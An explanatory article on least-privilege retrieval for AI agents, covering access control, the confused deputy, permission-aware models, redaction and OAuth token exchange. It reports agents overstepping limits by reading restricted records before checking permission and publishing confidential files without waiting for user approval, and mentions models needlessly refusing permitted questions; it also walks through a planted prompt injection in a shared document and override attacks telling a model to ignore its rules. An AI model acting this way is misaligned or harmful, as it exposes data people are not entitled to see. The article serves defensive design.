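# Least-Privilege Retrieval for AI Agents: Requester-Scoped Tokens, Allowlists and Leakage Through Summaries

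## How an AI agent retrieves documents, and on whose authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what steps to take towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, such as a search function or a mail program. Companies connect agents to their document stores so that employees can ask questions in plain language and get answers drawn from wikis, contracts and email. The agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this technique the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*.

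An AI agent usually serves many people, who are not all allowed to read the same documents. The requester is the person the agent is working for at a given moment. Least-privilege retrieval means that the agent reads only what the requester is allowed to read and the task needs. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of agents in simulated companies, write that an agent typically has much broader access than any single requester is entitled to. The agent often logs in with a service account, which belongs to a program and can in many cases read everything in the system.

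### One question in a shared channel

Ana is an engineer, Ben works in human resources and Carl is an outside contractor. They share a chat channel where an agent answers questions. All three can open the launch plan, which links to an incident report. Ana and Ben can open the incident report, which links to a reorganisation memo that only Ben can open. A salary table was meant for Ben alone, but someone mistakenly shared it with all employees, so Ana can open it too. Carl cannot, because he is not an employee. The table's notes column mentions bonuses that depend on the launch date.

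Ana asks the agent in the channel what could delay the launch.

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program cuts each of the company's documents into chunks, passages short enough to search and to hand to a model. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), with some overlap between chunks. This is fast but, as Tang and colleagues note, breaks text off in mid-thought. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, with similar meanings close together. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for a particle-physics experiment, explains that documents are cut first because the embedding model gives every passage one list of the same length, so a long document on several topics would lose detail.

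When Ana's question arrives, the same model embeds the question, and the search tool compares it with the chunks, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The tool returns the k chunks with the highest scores. Suppose k is 3, two chunks of the launch plan score 0.84 and 0.79, and a chunk of the salary table scores 0.71 because of its notes column.

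A fixed pipeline would stop searching there and write. According to Tang and colleagues, an agent differs because the model decides as it goes whether to search, what to look for, and when to stop. *PARSER* (2026), a paper on agents that work through very long texts, includes a plain version of this loop as a baseline. The agent starts with only the question and sends the retrieval tool a query in ordinary words. It gets back the three best chunks, then either searches again or answers. Ana's agent can also open links. It follows a link in the launch plan to the incident report, and another from there to the reorganisation memo. Adding material to the first results in this way is called retrieval expansion.

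The software that runs the agent then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a standard template that starts with an instruction to answer only from the material provided and to cite it, followed by the chunks with their sources and then the question. The model writes the answer, and the agent posts it in the channel.

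If the agent uses a service account that can read everything, nothing blocks it at any step. Its context then holds passages from all four documents, and a thorough answer would mention the unrepaired database fault, the plan to dissolve the team repairing it, and the two engineers whose bonuses depend on the date. Ana and Carl, who reads the same channel, would then learn of a reorganisation that only Ben is allowed to read about, even though the search worked well and nobody broke into anything.

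### Relevance and permission

The similarity formula compares only the question and the chunk, so the score is the same whether Ana or someone else is asking. Ranking therefore cannot keep two departments' documents separate when both write about the same product. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that keyword search has the same gap, as do systems that combine it with similarity search. They measured the effect using artificial embeddings, built so that documents from different tenants (organisations or departments whose data must stay separate in a shared system) had a similarity of about 0.95. Search without a permission check returned another tenant's material for 52% of queries.

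*AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for a governance layer over company AI systems, observes that many such systems begin purely as relevance engines. It warns that similarity search may bring up sensitive text that ordinary application permissions would have hidden. The salary table is a milder case, because Ana could have opened it at any time. She had no reason to look in Ben's folders, but now she has seen the table because she asked about something else.

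### Who may read what

The ranking lacks both authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use the word "principal" for any entity that can receive authorisations, so Ana and the agent's service account are both principals. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a document and names the principals who may read it, and the memo's ACL has only one name.

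Lists of names take a lot of work to maintain. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards institute, explains that an owner decides on each entry before any request comes in, and that the entry stays until someone removes it, so people accumulate access over time. In role-based access control, an administrator instead gives each person one or more roles, such as manager or analyst, and each role carries a set of permissions. The salary table is open to the role "employee", so one wrong setting gave the whole staff access but still kept Carl out.

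Attribute-based access control decides each request when it arrives, by applying a rule to the attributes of the person, the document and the circumstances. In NIST's example, a single rule lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department see heart patients' files. A nurse practitioner who joins the department later gets access without any change to the rule or the records. A rule can also combine conditions, such as the person's location and recent training in handling medical data, whereas a role-based system would need a great many narrow roles to cover the combinations. NIST treats the two simpler schemes as special cases of this one, with identity or role as the only attribute.

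The choice of scheme matters less for an agent than one might expect, because each scheme determines whether a particular person may access a particular document. The documents a person may access make up that person's scope.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse quicker to investigate, because only the programs that held the misused privilege need examining. A service account that can read every document loses both advantages.

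Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have changed the permissions in the meantime. For Ana's question, the system must check authority when the agent opens the incident report and again when it opens the memo, in addition to checking the initial search.

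A further principle, fail-safe defaults, is the reason to prefer an allowlist, which permits only what it lists. If an administrator forgets an entry, somebody cannot open a document and complains. Forgetting an entry on a list of prohibitions instead lets somebody open a document they should not see, and quite possibly nobody notices.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain why these old rules are awkward to apply to an agent. Ana states a goal and the agent chooses the route. Different routes open different documents, so it is hard to list the necessary privileges in advance. A single action may also have effects in several tools and outside services, and complete mediation has to cover them all. They also point out that the tools available to an agent may let it do much more than it is authorised to do.

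### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

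The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the customer and the staff, and had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise its use. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file could not direct output to it.

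A confused deputy is a program with wide authority that can be made to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent with a service account fits this description, and in one respect it is worse than the compiler, because Tymshare's customer had to know the name of the billing file, while the agent finds the reorganisation memo for Ana even though she does not know it exists.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent that plans the work, any sub-agents to which it passes parts of the work, and the tools at the end of the chain. A valid credential shows which program is calling, but not whether the right principal has authorised this particular action for this task. Surapani and colleagues want a system to check that authorisation at every tool call.

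### The condition to enforce

Arceo and Narsing write the requirement for secure retrieval as a set:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

The agent retrieves a document from the whole collection D only if its relevance to the question q is at least the minimum θ and the user u has permission to read it under the access policy P.

That covers the person. It does not yet cover the agent, and Ana hardly means to lend the agent everything she can open each time she asks it something. Zhou and Zhang use the term "task grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent under stated conditions, within the organisation's policy. With r for the requester, a for the agent, t for the task and C for the context, the full condition is:

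for every item d in C: may_read(r, d) and permitted(a, t, d)

The requester must be allowed to read every item in the agent's context, and the agent must be permitted to use it for the task. This applies whether the item came from a search, a link, an earlier turn of the conversation or the agent's own notes. A requester-scoped token, a short-lived credential that lets an agent read only what its requester may read, is one way to enforce the first condition. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which covers agents that query company databases, places the checks outside the language model so that the model's output cannot expand its access to data.

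Applied to Ana's question, the condition gives these results:

| Document | Who can open it | How the agent reaches it | Readable by Ana? | Permitted for this task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch plan | Ana, Ben, Carl | Search | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report | Ana, Ben | Link in the launch plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reorganisation memo | Ben | Link in the incident report | No | No |
| Salary table | All employees, by mistake | Search | Yes | No |

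A check on the requester removes the memo but not the salary table, because the check relies on the same faulty setting that gave Ana access to the table. Only a limit on the task keeps the table out. The incident report passes both checks and belongs in Ana's context. But Carl, who reads the channel, is not allowed to open the report, so a correct context does not guarantee that everyone in the channel may see the answer.

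The agent must also decide what to tell Ana when her question touches both permitted and forbidden data. *Beyond Document Retrieval* gives a system three choices: refuse, answer from the permitted part with an explicit explanation, or ask the user to narrow the question. The explanation is honest, but it can disclose restricted information. NIST counts discovering an object among the operations that access control may restrict, and telling Ana that the agent left out a document about the launch reveals that the document exists.

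### Overreach, curiosity and planted text

An agent can break the condition without anyone encouraging it to. Zhao and Lin built 100 pairs of company tasks. The requester asks for the same thing in both versions of a pair, but a record somewhere in the system makes it permissible in one and forbidden in the other. In one task, the agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient and may open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. An agent that looks up the payment policy and the bank record at the same time may then find that verification failed and correctly refuse to pay, but it has already read the bank record.

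Across 11 model configurations, premature reads of this sort made up 78.3% of the 1,115 violations in the forbidden versions, and four in five of them came at the first step. Wrong decisions by an agent that already had sufficient evidence made up 9.3%. The proportions depend on the choice of tasks, 42 of which restrict reading. Still, the violations occurred without planted instructions, and the requester need not have meant any harm. An agent can easily overreach without malice because gathering widely is an effective way to answer questions.

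A curious insider has a legitimate account and asks for more than they should see. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer system was that the "intruder" might be an otherwise legitimate user. With an agent, such a person needs no technical skill, since Carl can just ask whether a reorganisation is coming. Arceo and Narsing tested a similar case with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) of 100 documents each and 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's material. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden chunk; with the check, none did. These queries were aimed at forbidden documents, so everyday questions would presumably leak less often.

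Prompt injection is text, planted in a document or message, that a model treats as an instruction. Suppose Carl can edit the launch plan and adds a line instructing any AI assistant to quote the reorganisation memo in full. The next time Ben asks about the launch, the agent reads that line and, if the model obeys it, fetches the memo. Ben may read the memo, so the permission check passes, and the agent posts the text in the channel, where Carl can see it. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. Checking the requester's permissions doesn't prevent the attack, because Carl can wait for someone with access to the memo to ask about the launch. Limiting what the agent can open for each task might still stop it, if the limit for questions about the launch excludes the memo.

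## Whether the model itself can decide what a requester may see

A company could keep the agent's broad access and rely on the model to tell each requester only what that person may know. This takes a few sentences in a prompt, whereas a permission check in the search tool needs up-to-date access rules from every system that holds documents. The model can also decide sentence by sentence what to share, while an ACL usually covers a whole document.

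Suppose the agent has followed the links from Ana's search as far as the reorganisation memo, which only Ben may open. A check could sit in any of five places:

| Where the check sits | What it does about the memo | Does the answering model read the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | States Ana's role and tells the model to leave out what she may not see | Yes |
| Trained model | Makes the model answer differently for each role | Yes |
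| Guard model | A second model judges whether Ana's role allows the question or the draft answer | Yes, unless the guard blocks the question first |
| Filter on the finished answer | Looks for restricted material in the answer and removes it | Yes |
| Fixed check before the context | Ordinary code compares Ana's permissions with the memo's ACL and drops the memo | No |

### Rules in the prompt

An instruction works only if the model applies access rules correctly. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark that *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) also uses, measures how well models do this. Its 40 kinds of permission, chosen with a panel of industry practitioners, include limits on region, budget and access for outside vendors. Each item describes a user's permissions and a request, and the model must choose full access, partial access or rejection. Easy items involve one permission, medium items three and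 hard items five.

The score is F1, which combines precision (for rejections, the share of the model's rejections that were right) with recall (the share of requests deserving rejection that the model rejected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the three decisions, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.77 on easy items, 0.64 on medium ones and 0.26 on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same. Some errors were elementary, such as not applying permission for the United States to Texas. Models also tended to answer "partial" when the rules clearly allowed or forbade the request.

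The scores on the hard items need some caution because errors in the answer key may partly explain them. Blind guessing among three equally common decisions would give an F1 of about 0.33, so a score of 0.26 suggests that the models' answers differ from the key in some systematic way. A language model wrote the items and the expected answers, though experts reviewed the reasoning behind the hard ones. The drop from one permission to three is better evidence, since those scores are well above guessing.

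Both models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well handle five rules better. But more capable agents do not necessarily protect private data better. AI Accelerator Institute's *Is your most capable AI agent also your biggest data leak* summarises a test of seven models, including GPT-5, Grok-3 and Kimi-K2, on simulated office work. Privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and the agents that were better at the tasks also committed more violations. LeadDev, which reports similar findings, attributes this partly to the amount of internal data agents gather, because they then fail to separate what the task needs from what is sensitive.

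A model can also be too strict. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), which covers models that turn questions into database queries, points out that a model may reject a question it could have answered from permitted data alone. A model that refused everything would never leak, so a useful test has to measure needless refusals as well as leaks.

A model can judge correctly that a requester may not see a record, but only after it has opened the record. In Zhao and Lin's simulated companies, agents mostly broke the rules by opening a restricted record before checking whether they were allowed to.

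### Permissions trained into the model

Developers can instead train a model to apply role-based access rules. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) tested three approaches: a classifier based on the small language model BERT, a classifier based on a larger model, and a model that generates answers based on the user's role.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two other attempts from 2025, SudoLM and Permissioned LLMs, as predecessors. SudoLM trains a model to release some of the knowledge stored in its parameters only to authorised users. Sun and colleagues think such training suits a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer, but blurs the boundaries when there are many roles and levels. They group Permissioned LLMs with methods that give each domain its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters. Adapters need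 more upkeep as the number of roles and domains grows.

PERMIT leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its layers. Sun and colleagues first gave a model the same question and document twice, once with a system prompt stating the user's access level and once without. They took the hidden state h of the last token at a chosen layer and subtracted:

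Δh = h(with permission) − h(without permission)

Over many questions, different permissions shifted the hidden state in different directions, and related permissions shifted it in similar ones. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, but just 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts.

A small correction along a few directions might therefore be enough to enforce a permission. PERMIT learns a matrix R that reduces the hidden state to 32 numbers, z = Rh. For each permission level k it also learns a matrix W and an offset b, which turn z into the values suited to that level. The new hidden state is:

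h′ = h + α Rᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z)

The bracket holds the change that level k requires. Rᵀ converts the change back to full size, and α, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.5, controls its strength. They trained R, W and b on questions paired with answers suited to each level. When a request arrives, the software loads the W and b for the requester's level, and the model writes its answer from the altered states. A "gated" variant multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a factor between 0 and 1.

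The test used hospital documents with four permission levels. When asked for a patient's personal details at the lowest level, the model said only that the visit concerned health. It added age, sex and symptoms at the second level, the name at the third, and the address and phone number at the highest. Sun and colleagues counted a leak whenever an answer contained text matching a forbidden field, and used F1 to measure how accurately answers gave the permitted facts. They compared PERMIT with a model that had no permission information, a model with the rules in its prompt, and ControlNet, an earlier method that also steers hidden states. In the attack, the question told the model to ignore its rules or to treat the user as an administrator.

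| Method | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leaks, Qwen2.5-7B | F1 | Leaks under attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission information | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 | not reported |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 | 14.0% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 | 7.8% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 | 1.0% |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.1% | 0.82 | 11.0% | 0.71 | 2.2% |

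With the prompt, one model leaked more than four times as often as the other, so a company relying on a prompt would have to retest it whenever the company changed models. PERMIT did much better on both models, and its answers were about as useful as those of the unrestricted model.

The leak counts are probably too low because text matching misses paraphrases, so an answer that hinted at a diagnosis in other words would count as safe. Each level also had only about 300 test questions, and zero leaks in 300 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 1%. Sun and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access control. PERMIT depends on another system to supply the requester's permission level.

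### Guards and filters around the model

A guard model may be unreliable when there are many permissions, even though it has a narrower job than the model that writes the answer. OrgAccess tested much the same job. Its models only had to choose a decision, not write an answer, and their scores still fell sharply as the number of permissions grew.

A guard also needs a threshold for how much risk to accept. Raising it blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more forbidden ones through. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a risk score from a model's hidden states and sets the limit for "safe" at the 95th percentile of the scores of authorised requests, so about one legitimate request in twenty lands above it.

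A filter on the finished answer has less information to work with. It can search for salary figures or for phrases copied from the memo. But the agent could tell Ana that the people repairing the database may not be around in spring without repeating any phrase from the memo. To recognise that disclosure, the filter would have to compare the answer with the memo's meaning, which again requires a model's judgement. An agent can also send a message or publish a page before there is a finished answer to filter.

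### The Cyberhaven publishing test

Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a test by the security company Cyberhaven in which the model's judgement was essentially the only barrier to disclosure. Five models worked as agents in a simulated marketing department and had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could access internal documents, including board papers and customer data, and the sensitive ones were identified as confidential.

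The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models did so in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two models in 30 of 40. In 16 of the open-weight runs, the agent published entire confidential files. The agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential but disclosed it anyway.

Asking a person for approval did not help much. The researchers had a simulated user tell the agents to use their own judgement. In 69 of the 87 disclosures the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. An approval step of this kind works only if the agent notices the problem, describes it accurately and waits for an answer.

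Cyberhaven sells data protection and has an interest in alarming results. It launched a security product for AI agents on 5 November, a few weeks before the report, though the test did not include that product (Cyberhaven, 2026). Human reviewers checked 29 of the runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the automated classification in 26. The disclosures were evidently real, but the rate comes from one invented company and one task, which ended in publication and so gave the agent ample opportunity to disclose something.

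Checking the requester's permissions might not have prevented this either, because a marketing employee may be allowed to read figures that the company does not want on its website. Business Quarter distinguishes permission to read information from permission to distribute it. An agent preparing an internal analysis may need only permission to read.

### Text that never enters the context

The case for a fixed check is that a model cannot repeat text it never received. Write the answer as the output of a function:

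answer = f(θ, q, C, s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, q for the question, C for the context and s for the random choices the model makes while writing. Suppose two versions of the company differ only in the memo, which dissolves the repair team in one and enlarges it in the other. If the check admits only documents Ana may read, and the memo doesn't affect which of those the agent selects, C is the same in both versions. The possible answers and their probabilities are therefore the same, so Ana can't learn anything about the memo's contents from the answer. This holds for any wording of the question and any model, even one that is easily manipulated.

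A check inside or around the model can only make disclosure less likely. If each attempt leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At PERMIT's 1.0% leak rate under attack, that chance exceeds one half after 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and repeating the same request may produce the same refusal every time, but an employee can keep rephrasing it. The fixed check has no such leak rate for repeated attempts to exploit, and in Arceo and Narsing's experiment it cut forbidden results to zero.

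A withheld memo can still influence the answer. This happens if a search tool finds the memo, removes it and reports that it removed something, or if a document Ana is allowed to read quotes the memo. Ana may also be able to work out the reorganisation from several permitted documents, for example ones that show a hiring freeze in the repair team and a new owner for its software. A colleague with the same access could draw the same conclusion, but an agent does it faster. Sun and colleagues mention such inference as a reason for controlling what a model does with its context, but their experiments don't test it because they count only restricted fields that appear in the answer.

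### Facts learned in training

If a company trains a model on its own documents, the facts enter the parameters θ, and a check on the context C has no effect on them. Ana could then learn about the reorganisation from the model even if its context was empty. SudoLM and the adapter methods address this case. PERMIT's tests supplied the restricted facts in the context, so its low leak rates are weak evidence of how well it protects facts stored in the parameters.

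The simplest remedy is to keep restricted documents out of training and let the agent retrieve them when someone with permission asks. Changes to an ACL then take effect at the next request, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned until someone retrains or replaces it. If a company does train on restricted text, it can limit the model to people who may read everything it was trained on. It can also train a separate adapter for each domain and apply the same rule to each, provided the software that chooses the adapter uses the requester's real permissions.

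### Documents that are only partly restricted

Suppose Ana may open the incident report, but one paragraph names the engineer who caused the fault, and only Ben should see the name. An access check on the whole document must either show Ana the name or withhold the rest of the report from her too. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar argue in *ACCESS DENIED INC* that simple filtering by clearance level can harm both performance and privacy, and they propose that models learn to follow access rules themselves.

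Labelled fields can be withheld without relying on the model. Sun and colleagues' example medical record has separate entries for name, identity number and telephone, and a short program could delete the forbidden ones before the model read the record. They did not include this among their baselines, so their results do not show that altering hidden states works better than deleting fields. The record's free-text account of the illness is harder to filter, because no label marks which sentence identifies the patient.

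*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses a model to redact retrieved text but doesn't show that model the user's question. An administrator writes constraints in plain language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. During indexing, the system attaches each constraint to the chunks with the most similar embeddings. When a question arrives, it retrieves the relevant chunks, ranks the constraints attached to them and keeps the best matches. The redacting model applies those constraints to the chunks, and the answering model then receives the redacted text together with the question.

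The separation follows from a rule Al Masoud and colleagues propose: if the output goes straight to an untrusted person, the prompt should not contain both unfiltered data and that person's unfiltered words. An instruction in the question therefore never reaches the redacting model. It may still take over the answering model, but the redacting model should have removed the names by then.

Al Masoud and colleagues tested two kinds of redaction on 20 artificial articles, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. Extractive redaction replaces sensitive words with placeholders, and the other kind rewrites the passage. They compared both with a single prompt containing the documents, the constraints and the question. The privacy score is the share of relevant constraints that an answer satisfies, and completeness measures how much of the harmless information it includes.

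| Method | Privacy | Privacy under attack | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Extractive redaction first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Running the check before the answering model made a large difference, especially when the question told the model to print its whole context. Extractive redaction still violated about one relevant constraint in six, even without an attack. In a separate test of the rewriting method, answering only from summaries raised privacy from 0.74 to 0.81 but cut completeness from 0.64 to 0.53, so it was no substitute. Larger models would probably redact better, but the experiments did not include any.

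Redaction also fails against someone who already knows part of the answer. In an example from Al Masoud and colleagues, a police database hides the names of people who committed minor offences. A user asks what offence John Doe committed, and the system replies that a man did not pay for parking. If the user knows that the database contains only one John Doe, they learn his offence even though the reply leaves out his name.

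The method also assumes that the documents contain no planted instructions, since the redacting model reads them in full. Al Masoud and colleagues consider this realistic for a small organisation where only trusted members can write to the collection. The assumption would not hold in Ana's company if Carl could edit the launch plan. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that few defences in this field had been tested against attackers who knew how the defence worked, so scores from a fixed attack like this one probably make the defence look stronger than it is.

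Xu and colleagues list SD-RAG among the controls that act after retrieval and treat authorisation as a separate layer. A company can use both, with a fixed check that removes the memo and a model that redacts only documents like the incident report. If the model misses a sentence, Ana sees an engineer's name she should not have seen, but the model cannot leak the memo because the check has already removed it.

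## Tokens that carry the requester's identity and permissions

A fixed check on Ana's permissions works only if the document store can identify a request as made on her behalf. The store receives only a call from the agent's software, so it has to rely on the credential sent with that call.

OAuth, a widely used standard for such credentials, lets a person give an application access to their data without sharing their password. The person signs in, an authorisation server issues an access token, and the application sends that token with each request. The token usually carries OAuth scopes, short strings such as "files:read" that limit what the application may do.

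### Service accounts, impersonation and delegation

An agent with a shared service account sends the same credential for every requester. The document store cannot distinguish one requester from another, and its log shows only that the agent opened a document.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two alternatives. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Ana, and the store treats the agent as if it were her. The authorisation server can still limit the token to certain operations, a short time or a single use. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both of them.

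| | Shared service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the token names | The agent | Ana | Ana and the agent |
| What the store does when the agent asks for the memo | Returns it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Can the store apply a special rule to agents? | Yes, but the same one for every requester | No | Yes |
| What the log shows for the incident report | The agent opened it | Ana opened it | The agent opened it for Ana |

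Impersonation is easy to add to an existing store, because the store already handles requests from Ana. But if planted text led the agent to open hundreds of files, the log would wrongly show that Ana had opened them herself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that agents should therefore have their own identities and should act only when a user has delegated authority to them. The system would check each action against both the agent's identity and the delegated authority.

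Companies seem to be some way from achieving this. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let them contest it afterwards.

### Exchanging tokens for Ana's question

Suppose Ana has already signed in to the agent, so its software holds a token that identifies her. That token is for use at the authorisation server, and the document store would reject it. The software therefore asks the authorisation server to exchange it for one that the store will accept. The main parts of the request are:

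| Parameter | Value for Ana's question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | Token exchange | States what kind of request this is |
| subject_token | Ana's token | Identifies the person the agent is working for |
| actor_token | The agent's own token | Identifies the program that will use the new token |
| resource | Address of the document store | Names the service where the agent will use the new token |
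| scope | files:read | Lists the OAuth scopes the agent wants |

The actor token is optional, but without it the result can only be impersonation.

The authorisation server first authenticates the agent's software. If it skipped this step, anyone who stole Ana's token could exchange it for others. It then validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can help with that decision, because it may contain an entry called "may_act" that names the agent. If the request also complies with company policy, the server issues a new token. Its decoded contents might look like this:

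```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "launch-agent" },
  "aud": "https://documents.company.example",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The issuer (iss) is the authorisation server, the subject (sub) is Ana and the actor (act) is the agent. The audience (aud) is the service that should accept the token, not the people who read the chat channel. The last two numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, so this token lasts five minutes. The authorisation server signs the token, so replacing Ana's name with Ben's would make the signature invalid.

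The agent sends the token with each request to the store. The store checks the signature, issuer, audience, expiry time and OAuth scopes, and then looks for Ana in the ACL of the document the agent wants. In effect, it returns a document d only if:

may_read(Ana, d) and covered(OAuth scopes, d) and permitted(agent, d)

The agent gets the launch plan and the incident report but not the memo. It can still get the salary table, because the token contains no information about the task.

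The token does not list the documents Ana may read either. As Ibrahim and Li explain, OAuth scopes limit what an application may do for a user, while the service that holds the data decides whether to grant access. Nobody can update a token after the server has issued it, so if Ben removed Ana from an ACL a minute later, a list inside the token would be out of date. The store instead applies the change at her next request.

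Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a single event that does not tie the new token to the original. If an administrator revokes Ana's original token, the new one may therefore keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to make it last minutes instead of hours.

The agent's software can also request more access than it needs if it asks for several things at once, because a request that names multiple services and OAuth scopes covers every combination of the two. If the agent needs to write to the wiki and read from the human resources system, a single request for "read" and "write" at both would also include permission to write to the human resources system. Two separate tokens would avoid this.

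### Limits on where a token works and who can use it

Suppose an attacker takes control of an outside calendar tool that Ana's agent also uses. The attacker can take the token that the agent sent to the calendar and try it at the document store. Audience restriction stops this, because the store finds the calendar's address in the token and rejects the token. The client states the intended service in the "resource" parameter, which RFC 8707 defines for OAuth in general. The protection works only if the authorisation server records that service in the token and every service checks it.

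Even with audience restriction, a thief can use a stolen token at the service it was issued for, because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A method called DPoP ties a token to one holder. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The software then signs a short proof for each request with the private key, which someone who copied the token from a log would not have. The service checks the signature and compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the token.

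Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) include DPoP in their proposal for access across applications, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. They warn that an authorisation server might ignore the key without reporting an error, so the client should check what it receives for the key's fingerprint. DPoP offers little protection if an attacker can also use the private key or persuade the agent to make the request.

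Macaroons are tokens that a holder can narrow without going back to the authorisation server. A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of restrictions, called caveats. It is sealed with HMAC, a function whose output nobody can compute without the right key. The issuer has a secret key K and computes:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon includes only the last value of s. Suppose the issuer gives Ana's agent a macaroon with the caveat "user = ana" and the value s₁. Before passing it to a tool that reads files, the agent adds the caveat "folder = launch" and replaces s₁ with s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "folder = launch"). The tool can add more caveats in the same way, but to remove the folder caveat it would need s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. The document store has K, so it can repeat the calculation, check that the result matches, and check that the request satisfies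 every caveat. The agent still has the original macaroon, so the folder caveat restricts only the tool.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with permissions chosen by how closely they match the meaning of the task. The cryptography prevents later holders from widening those permissions, but it cannot detect whether they were too broad to begin with.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

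The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool or data, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that calls it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the 28 July 2026 version as the fifth release and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits.

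Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. HTTP servers that support authorisation should follow the specification. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the client should instead take credentials from their environment, such as a key in the machine's settings. That key might belong to Ana or to the whole company.

For a server that follows the specification, the process runs as follows:

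1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to an authorisation server. It should also list the OAuth scopes the client needs, for example "files:read".
2. The client opens a browser, where Ana signs in and approves the access. The request names the MCP server in the "resource" parameter.
3. The browser brings back a code, which the client exchanges for an access token, naming the MCP server again. The client must also present a secret that it created at the start, so a stolen code is useless on its own.
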